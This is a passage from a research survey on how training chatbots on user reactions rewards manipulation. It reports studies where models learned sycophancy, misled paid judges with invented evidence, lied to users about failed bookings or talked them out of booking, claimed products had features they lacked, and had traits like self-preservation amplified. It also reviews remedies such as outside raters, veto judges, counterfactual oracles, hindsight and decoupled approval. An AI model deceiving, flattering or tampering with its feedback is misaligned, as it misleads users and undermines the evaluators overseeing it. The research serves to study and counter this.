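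Even in programming, users cannot notice everything. A security flaw may go undetected for months after the edit has counted as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between messages, so users will judge complete results instead of single edits. Those judgments should be better evidence of quality, but long turns provide weaker protection.

### Do users reward harmful replies?

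Anthropic has published the largest body of field data on how people rate potentially harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": a conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write to a partner. A language model rated the severity of each on a four-level scale, and over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

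The researchers applied this to more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds and was similar across subject areas.

When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were still above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but far below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or accepted its moral judgement against their own values. Many of these latter users expressed regret, which probably explains the low ratings. Some came back to say "it wasn't me" after sending messages that Claude had drafted for them.

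A one-turn reward could easily miss that regret. Many users accepted the draft with a word such as "perfect" when they read it, and a one-turn reward would credit that reaction. The ratings in this study apply to whole conversations, so a thumbs-down could reflect what happened after the user sent the message. Counting later reactions would help in these cases, but it would do less for false beliefs. Like Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

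The harmful part of a conversation may not be the reason users gave it a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for validation may also give higher ratings in general, and people who rate at all may be unusual. But if users generally recognized and disliked this kind of conversation, its ratings should have been below average, and they were not.

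Such conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076 per cent had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. The risk varies greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development. This is one reason Cursor's experience may not transfer to general chatbots. It also makes Meta's result more worrying, because relationship support was among the uses where training on hearts increased hearts the most.

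In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. The study does not support attributing this increase to training on user approval. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual. The people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

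Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one kind of reward model favours disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used the reward model to select the reply it scored highest from a growing number of candidates, which imitates increasingly strong training. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share among the selected replies would rise as the number of candidates grew.

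The share of disempowering replies barely changed. This reward model had learned to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. It did not strongly favour disempowering replies, as the thumbs data might have suggested, but it did not reliably score them lower either. The grader that labelled replies as disempowering was noisy, sometimes giving different labels to replies with no apparent difference. Sharma and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on the raw thumbs ratings, which might have raised the share.

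## Do raters outside the conversation solve the problem?

Paying people to judge replies to somebody else's prompts takes the user's state of mind out of the chain of causes that leads to the reward. With an outside rater, the causes run

reply → rater's judgement → reward.

The reply may still change the user, but the reasoning behind MONA's theorem implies that the model has no control incentive over the user's mood or beliefs. It has an incentive to control the rater's judgement instead, so whether outside raters solve the problem depends largely on how easy they are to sway.

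Outside raters are in some ways harder to sway than users. Flattering a business plan does little for the mood of a stranger who doesn't own it, and without the mood effect in the earlier example, the candid reply wins by 3 to 1. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports in its title that a history with the user tends to make models more agreeable. A rater can read that history without having spent weeks confiding in the chatbot. Raters can also take time to look things up, whereas users often ask because they don't know the answer, and react at once.

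### A judge the model knows nothing about

Another difference, Williams and colleagues point out, is that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can't exploit that person's quirks. It can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average.

In their therapy simulation, the chatbot learned to flatter just the gameable 2 per cent because it could tell them from the other users. Suppose instead that hired raters had the same mix of tastes, and the model could not tell who would score which reply. With a gain of about 4.3 points from gameable raters and a loss of about 5.4 from the rest, harmful validation would change the expected score by

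0.02 × 4.3 − 0.98 × 5.4 ≈ −5.2 points,

and training would discourage it for everyone.

The main exception is a rater who also chats with the model. Anthropic's early crowdworkers rated replies in their own conversations, and Williams and colleagues consider this closer to user feedback because the messages reveal information about the rater. So even paid raters have to score replies to prompts that someone else wrote.

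### Sycophancy under ordinary RLHF

Keeping the rater anonymous doesn't help where most raters share a weakness. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. To test whether human feedback encouraged it, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in terms of 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict from those features which reply the crowdworker had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

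But these crowdworkers were rating replies in their own conversations. The user whose beliefs a reply matched was also its rater, so the result provides little evidence about raters outside the conversation.

A smaller experiment in the same paper did use outside raters. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of replies, one explaining the error and the other agreeing with it. The agreeing replies were persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each from 4,096 attempts. The workers usually preferred the reply that explained the error, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human judgements, did worse. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing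 reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

Later work explains how a mild preference for agreement can grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized form of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes. Suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's false claim with probability p, and that the average multiplier is m₁ for agreeing replies and m₀ for corrections. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

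p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. For example, if a model agrees 20 per cent of the time and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction, agreement rises to about 40 per cent at β = 1 and 83 per cent at β = 3. If the model almost never agrees with the claim at first, training with a small β changes it very little.

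Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on many quiz questions about which the user held a wrong belief. For each question, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the rewards.

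They suggest that a rater might prefer agreement because the rater shares the user's false belief or finds the supportive reply kinder. Having someone other than the prompt's author score the replies makes the first reason less likely to apply but has much less effect on the second. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people judge replies to their own prompts than when independent raters judge them. They did not test this, though that comparison would show most directly how much outside raters help.

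Raters' preferences also do not explain all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every version with further training. That training includes imitating sample answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not show that raters' preferences were the cause. What such tests measure is also somewhat unclear. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) observes that research on sycophancy does not examine whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

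### When raters cannot check the answer

Time to check facts should be one of an outside rater's main advantages. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for paid judges to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, who had the passage and three minutes per answer. In the other task, a model wrote programs. The judges were 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own.

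These people judged the models before and after training but did not supply the training reward. For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two replies to their own prompts. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests.

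| Task and training reward | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved more of the models' outputs after training, although hardly any more were correct. The models had become better at inventing evidence and at keeping a wrong argument consistent. Their faulty programs became harder to read and passed all the tests that judges wrote for them. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless.

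However, this is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a passage without seeing the passage. (Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users.) The model in training saw only a short piece of the passage, and in 86 to 88 per cent of examples that piece did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, only to sound convincing.

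Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and fixed some smaller problems. Training with a general reward model now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human study, the version with the specialized reward model or the programming experiment, so they have not shown that the judges' errors would disappear. Wen and colleagues consider the missing information realistic, because human judges often lack it too.

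Both experiments fit the explanation that judges can reward only how convincing an answer sounds when they lack the evidence to check it, and that giving them the evidence makes a correct answer the easier way to earn a high score. Outside raters therefore protect against deception only as far as the developer gives them the documents, tools and time they need. The dispute also weakens an argument by Williams and colleagues, who treated Wen and colleagues' results as a conservative estimate of how much training on user feedback would mislead real users. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

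### When the model supplies the choices

Raters can also reinforce a trait that none of them wants, even if they judge every pair of replies correctly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) traces this to two features of RLHF. The model in training writes the replies that raters compare, and each comparison records which reply raters preferred but not why. If the model's best replies share an unwanted trait, raters who choose those replies will reinforce the trait too.

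To demonstrate this, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give either a good reply that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not whenever a prompt contained "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers paired the best and worst replies, only the best mentioned "AI" in 41.21 per cent of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12 per cent. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.05 against 1.31 per cent. After RLHF on GPT-4.1's rankings, the share of replies mentioning "AI" rose from 19.4 per cent to nearly 100.

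When two replies had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. Four independent reward models also scored replies without the word higher when the content was similar. Selecting replies with those models still made the word more common, because the replies that contained it were better. The same procedure amplified all nine other traits the researchers tried, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a tendency towards self-preservation.

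Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. But the link need not be strong. Choosing the best of 16 replies raised the share with "AI" from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent when those replies were only slightly better, though the share did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good. So if a chatbot's most flattering replies also happened to be its clearest, raters who cared only about clarity could make it more flattering.

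The tested remedies had drawbacks. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons largely suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but the replies also improved more slowly. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are ambiguous in the same way, so these results don't favour user reactions over outside ratings, but they do mean that using a neutral judge doesn't guarantee a chatbot will avoid unwanted traits.

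### Letting users react and an outside judge filter

A developer might hope to combine the two sources by training on users' reactions but discarding any conversation that an outside judge considers harmful. Williams and colleagues tried this in all four of their simulated settings, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They called it a veto model and tested four versions:

- The normal version asked whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful.
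- The constitution version asked the same question but supplied a list of written principles.
- The 5-point version rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded every conversation that scored above 2.
- The negative-training version used the normal question but turned the rejected conversations into bad examples instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the 5-point scale and negative training did not add up when the two were combined. The judge filtered fairly well in therapy talk and political questions, where the conversations it let through were much less harmful than the model's average output. The model could still learn to produce harmful replies from the borderline cases that remained. In action advice, the judge often missed the subtle encouragement that made users take risks.

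The clearest failure was in booking assistance. Filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether the trip was a good idea. The judge let much of this through, even though it had access to the error message, which the user could not see, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception.

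The order of the two steps helps to explain this. A veto removes some replies, and users' reactions then rank the rest. Suppose that 100 replies include 10 lies that users rate 9, 10 attempts to discourage the booking that they rate 7, and 80 honest error reports that they rate 3. Without a filter, the top six are all lies. If the judge catches every lie and misses every attempt to discourage the booking, the top six are all of the latter kind. The filter has improved the average reply in the training data, yet every example that training reinforces is still manipulative. (These numbers are invented.)

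A better judge than GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small by 2026 standards, would narrow the gap. But training can reinforce whatever the judge misses, so the judge must detect subtle steering as well as obvious harm. Including an outside score in the reward would help more than a veto, because a barely acceptable reply would then rank below a good one. Baldo and colleagues used penalties this way in counselling training. How far such a score offsets a user's pleasure at being flattered depends on how heavily each is weighted, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests.

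### What outside ratings cost

Raters who don't know the user must judge replies by general standards. They may mark down a blunt reply that the user asked for, or approve advice that ignores something the user mentioned last month. Giving them the user's history helps, but it exposes private conversations to strangers. People are most likely to want privacy when they talk about health and relationships, which is also where flattery is most dangerous.

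Outside raters also judge before anyone has tried the advice. MONA is designed to use approval of this kind, but a plausible reply that fails in practice may keep its high score. Showing raters what happened next would give them better evidence, but ratings made in hindsight would bring back part of the problem.

Outside raters also cost money, whereas users react for free. Wen and colleagues paid their readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and paid up to $9 for a judgement of a program. At the readers' rates, a million judgements would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. Language models can judge far more cheaply, but Williams and colleagues expect them to be exploitable too.

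Even well-informed and well-paid outside raters remove only part of the incentive to influence people. If only outside raters score the replies, training doesn't reward a model for putting users in a generous mood or changing their beliefs, and the model can't tailor its flattery to a rater it has no information about. But training can still reward replies that persuade or please raters in general, including some that harm users, such as warm encouragement of a false belief that the rater cannot check. And if a developer uses users' reactions to rank the replies that pass an outside check, training again rewards influencing the user wherever the check doesn't detect it.

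## Can a reaction be judged as if the reply had not influenced the user?

Users know things about their own needs that outside raters don't, but a reply can sway their judgement. Counterfactual evaluation would keep the user as the judge, but score each reply by the judgement the user would have made if the reply had not influenced them.

Let θ_y be the user's state of mind after reading reply y, and θ_∅ the state they would have been in without its influence. The two kinds of reward are then

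ordinary reaction reward: E[g(u′(x, y, θ_y))]

counterfactual evaluation: E[g(u′(x, y, θ_∅))].

The user judges the same reply in both cases, but in a different state of mind. In the business-plan example, holding the user's mood at its level before the reply cuts the flattering reply's score from 6 to 1. The candid reply keeps its 3, so training favours candour again. By the reasoning behind MONA's theorem, the model also loses its control incentive over the user's mood, because the reply can no longer affect the reward by changing that mood.

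In practice, people can't read a reply and stay unaffected by it, so a developer has to approximate this score.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

One approach is to train only on answers that never reach anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for oracles, AI systems that can do nothing except answer questions. They worried that a powerful oracle might choose answers that manipulate its readers, for example into giving it more control. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

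1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's future profit.
2. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automated judge waits for the true value of F and scores the answer.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², so the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting its true expectation of F. An erased answer cannot affect F, so the best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction.

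Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. As intended, the network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions could instead have predicted 10.5 for the same company, which would then have earned 10.5.

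A chatbot developer could use this method for forecasts, such as a business plan's first-year revenue. It suits advice much less well, because advice only helps if someone reads it, and a user can't react to a hidden reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. They also warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first could then base its answer on what people will do after reading the second's answer. Chatbot users could create the same problem, since they would probably ask again if an answer disappeared.

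*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Users would then always get their answers, but the method would depend on how well that model predicts what would happen if they didn't.

### Leaving out the effect through the user

A developer could instead show every reply and remove one of its effects from the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. For a single decision, their diagram has two paths from the action to the reward. Applied to a chatbot, these could be

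reply → quality of the help → reward

reply → user's state of mind → reward.

A path-specific objective keeps the first path and cuts the second. If the chatbot takes action a, the objective is

R(Sₐ, Z_ā),

where Sₐ is the ordinary part of the world after that action, and Z_ā is the delicate part as it would have been after some default action ā. For the business plan, the default might be a plain acknowledgement. The score would then combine the actual content of the flattering reply with the mood of someone who had read only the acknowledgement.

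In the paper's toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a chatbot could adapt to a user's good mood without being rewarded for causing it.

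This method suits one-turn rewards better than longer ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments can identify path-specific effects over one time step, but identifying longer effects requires further assumptions, such as those built into a simulator. Even for one step, a developer would need some measure of the user's state of mind, which the three researchers concede can be hard to observe. They suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state: simulate what a trusted default policy would have produced, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or keep the state as it was at the start.

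The researchers tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They treated readers' interests as delicate and readers' loyalty as something the system was allowed to influence. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

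But the drift didn't stop, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because readers in the simulation always became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless, a condition the paper calls stability. That condition may fail if, for instance, the content that most interests someone also radicalizes them. A chatbot could likewise earn a high score for the quality of its encouragement and still leave a user overconfident, even though the overconfidence didn't raise its score. Neither of the paper's experiments used a language model.

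### Judging by the person the user would have become

Over a long relationship with a chatbot, holding someone's state of mind fixed becomes unreasonable, because people change their minds anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore include a "natural shifts" objective among the eight they compare. It averages over the states the person might have reached if the system had done nothing. For each step t, the score is

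Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | doing nothing) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Suppose a therapy user endorses an unhealthy habit, but without the chatbot he would by now have had a 70 per cent chance of questioning it. In this invented example, he would rate encouragement of the habit +10 if he still endorsed it and −20 if he had come to question it. The encouragement therefore scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, whereas a score based only on his original preferences would have been +10. Bob would never have become a conspiracy theorist by himself, so showing him conspiracy theories would still score −100, even after the system had converted him.

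The objective has two main weaknesses. One is that even a user the system has not yet influenced may reward harmful influence. In the clickbait example, a user who still trusts the headlines prefers the misleading one, so judging every recommendation by that user's preferences keeps favouring clickbait. Counterfactual evaluation would also have given high scores to the harmful replies in Williams and colleagues' therapy simulation, because the gameable users wanted encouragement from the start.

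Carroll and colleagues give another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. Left alone, he would keep the ambition without acting on it. The natural shifts objective scores outcomes by the preferences he would have if left alone, so it favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would be unhappy as a poet.

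The other weakness is that the objective doesn't reward helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. A stricter version forbids any influence on how preferences develop, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy that satisfies it is to do nothing.

It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a chatbot. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, approximated it for recommender systems with random recommendations. They trained a model on records of simulated users' choices, used it to predict how preferences would change under new recommenders, and penalized departures from the changes expected under random recommendations. By their measure, a long-horizon recommender did 35 per cent worse than a myopic one, which did 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty.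 Both unpenalized recommenders pushed users' preferences towards one spot, the myopic one less strongly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method will penalize some safe policies.

Random replies would make a poor baseline for a conversation. Using no reply as the baseline is also difficult, because someone who got no answer about their business plan might ask a friend, search the web or try another chatbot, and each would affect them differently. A developer would have to choose one of these as the baseline, and the choice would change the scores.

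### Nobody observes the counterfactual reaction

All these methods need the judgement of someone who knows what a reply says but hasn't been influenced by it, and no user ever gives that judgement. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes part of the problem using potential outcomes, an idea from causal statistics. Each person has a hypothetical preference between any two replies, but the data contain preferences only for the pairs that person saw. A developer can estimate some of the missing preferences by randomly showing different replies to similar people. The uninfluenced judgement that counterfactual evaluation needs is harder to get.

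A developer would therefore need a model of the user. Recent work builds such models, though for somewhat different purposes. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant drafts a reply, predicts how a simulated user would respond and revises the draft. The user sees only the last draft. To train the predictions, the researchers later ask the user how it would have replied to each discarded draft. They call the answers counterfactual replies, but the user answers as if it had read the draft, so the answers include the draft's influence. If flattery in a draft would have made the user respond more warmly, the prediction should reflect that.

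*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on a learned model of users' engagement. When the researchers changed past five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the model's predictions for the same item changed. So the model can make predictions for a user with a different past, which is a step towards making them for a user in a different state of mind. But the paper describes the model as a useful proxy, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

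An agent can also learn to exploit a simulated user during training. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared agents trained with two versions of the same simulator, one whose replies varied a lot and one whose replies varied little. The agent trained with the more predictable simulator got higher rewards, but its real competence fell as it learned the simulator's quirks. The paper recommends more varied simulators. This kind of exploitation could be hard to notice in counterfactual evaluation, because there is no real uninfluenced reaction to compare with the simulated one.

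A developer can run a language model twice, with and without a given influence. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, wanted a model to ignore pressure from a confident user but still respond to evidence. Their method reruns the model in a context without the pressure and uses the model's report from that run as a reference. On their benchmark, the model resisted pressure and accepted evidence essentially every time, though they regard this as an upper bound for cases where one can construct such a reference. The method protects a model from a user's influence, but the same approach can't protect users from a model's flattery because nobody can rerun a person without it.

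A more modest option is to make the reward model ignore features that shouldn't matter. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train reward models whose scores stay the same when irrelevant variables change, and report less bias towards long or sycophantic replies. This could reduce the reward for flattery without requiring a full model of the user, but the developer still has to specify which variables are irrelevant.

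### Removing influence can also remove teaching

A good reply often works by changing what the user believes. Suppose a user's business plan leaves out tax, and a candid reply points this out. At first the user thinks the criticism is wrong and would rate the reply 2, but after checking the sums they would rate it 5 (the numbers are again invented). If the original user would rate a flattering reply 3, then holding their beliefs fixed ranks the flattering reply above the candid one, and letting them learn reverses the order. Holding the wrong part of the user's state of mind fixed can therefore make training worse than using the raw reaction.

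A developer might therefore freeze the user's mood but let beliefs change. That would credit the tax lesson, but it would also credit a reply that convinced the user, without good reason, that the plan was brilliant. So it also matters how the belief changed. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) treats rational persuasion as legitimate and manipulation as morally dubious. It warns that rewarding effective influence creates a strong incentive to move from rational persuasion to manipulation.

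The text of a reply may not show whether its influence is legitimate or manipulative. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tells someone to stand up. If the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge supports their interests, but if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules, it may be exploitative. The paper concludes that current frameworks cannot reliably tell support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation apart. Looking for a bad intention doesn't solve this either, because a system's influence may have no identifiable human intention behind it (*The Ethics of Generative AI*, 2025).

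Carroll and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Any objective defined only in terms of states, actions and rewards must treat Bob's conversion and the personal trainer's nudge alike, so anyone who objects to one and approves of the other will think it gets at least one wrong. More information about the cases could distinguish them, but somebody would have to decide which information matters.

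They also propose a cautious rule that avoids choosing between a person's selves by allowing influence only if every self the person could become rates the result at least as highly as having no system at all. The rule could allow teaching someone a skill they will always be glad of. It forbids the trainer's nudge because the tired client objects, and in that example it allows only doing nothing. A developer who wants a more useful system has to make a moral judgement that others could dispute.

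At present that judgement would probably fall to the company that trains the chatbot, which has its own interests. In the news simulation, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt assumed that building loyalty through good service was fine. A chatbot company might make the same assumption, but a lonely user's loyalty can also be dependence. Users could have a say, for instance by choosing whether they want encouragement or criticism before they see a reply. That reply could not have influenced their choice, though earlier replies might have.

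### Letting the consequences correct the judgement

Hindsight evaluation doesn't try to remove the reply's influence. It shows the judge what the influence led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate advice immediately are partly rating their own forecast of how things will turn out, and that a chatbot can make this forecast too rosy. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a user reads the advice and makes a decision, another model simulates the result, and the evaluator sees that result before rating the advice. The simulation can leave the conversation out of its prompt, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by misleading it. (Kleine Buening and colleagues also use the word "hindsight", but for the user's next message, which comes before most consequences.)

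The main experiment simulated a shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The true value was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product they bought lacked a required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes, and the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training.

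When trained on immediate ratings, a small Llama-2 chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97, while the true value to customers was −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, the satisfaction rating was 0.41, but the true value rose to 0.18. The true value was still 0.12 when the outcomes were simulated by the chatbot's own model, which was weaker. The simulation therefore didn't have to be very good, at least when the question was whether a television had the right resolution.

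Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3 chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products that had to meet an assigned requirement. Participants rated the service when they decided whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
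| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants gave the two chatbots almost identical immediate ratings, although one was much more likely to mislead people. A one-turn reward could not have distinguished them. Participants chose from a short menu of questions and received prewritten answers, so the study provides little evidence about open conversation, but it is unusually direct evidence that real people can fail to notice deception when they first react.

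Farquhar and colleagues, in the MONA paper, object that hindsight feedback invites multi-step reward hacking. A rating that depends on what happened after the advice rewards the chatbot for whatever steps led to that result, including steps the evaluator wouldn't have approved beforehand. They cite the loan experiment, where reward hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes. They would rather keep judging advice before its results are known and improve the judges.

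The theory behind hindsight sharpens the conflict. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach those of an ideal judge as the evaluator sees more future steps. Their bound on the remaining error in the comparison is

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where N is the number of steps shown. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the reward covers a long future, which is what myopic training is meant to avoid.

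Both sides can be right about different cases. In the shop, the outcome was a fact about a product that the chatbot could not change, and steering a customer to the wrong television lowered the rating. In the loan office, the forbidden use of nationality improved the measured outcome, so looking further ahead only strengthened the incentive to use it. The two groups also have different systems in mind. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and are more concerned about future ones whose plans people cannot follow. For a shopping assistant today, judging replies in hindsight looks clearly better than using an immediate thumbs-up.

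Rating a reply in hindsight is riskier when the outcome is the user's own state of mind. If Bob is the evaluator after his conversion, his rating only confirms that he is pleased to have converted. Simulated consequences can also be misleadingly pleasant. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, where dangerous actions turned out well, a rating made in hindsight would have rewarded the chatbot for leaving out the warnings.

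## Does asking for approval of a separate reply remove the incentive?

Counterfactual evaluation needs a judgement that nobody can observe, whereas decoupled approval uses one that a developer could collect. For each user message, the chatbot writes two replies independently. The user receives one, somebody judges the other, and training adjusts the model using only the judged reply. Flattery in the sent reply may still make the judge more generous, but the higher score then goes to a reply that didn't cause that generosity.

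Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed the method at DeepMind for agents in general, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their opening example is a personal assistant that is trained on its user's satisfaction ratings and may learn to make the user easier to please. They call it tampering when an agent interferes with the process that produces its feedback instead of doing the task better.

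### From approval-directed agents to a second reply

The method builds on approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over, and takes the one with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the move that the overseer thinks is best, even if a stronger one exists. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the intuition that such a system would not lie to its supervisors because they would not want it to, but adds that this sounds much simpler than it is.

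If the overseer rates an action after the agent has taken it, the action may already have changed the overseer. In a later version of Christiano's proposal, the agent takes most actions without review but occasionally sends a human a description of an action instead, so the human scores it before it happens. Uesato and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which a human scores every action before the agent takes it, but they consider it impractical. They get a similar effect by sampling the judged action separately from the one taken, which lets the human judge later. In a post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues say the method is closely related to counterfactual oracles, which also never learn from an answer that people have read.

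### Why an equal shift cancels

Let s be the situation, which for a chatbot includes the user's message and everything before it. The chatbot samples a reply a to send and, independently, a reply k to be judged, both from its policy π(· | s). Let δ(s, k) be the approval that k would get from a judge whom a had not influenced. Sending a leads to a new situation s′, which shifts the judge's score by some amount c(s′). The recorded score is

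d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).

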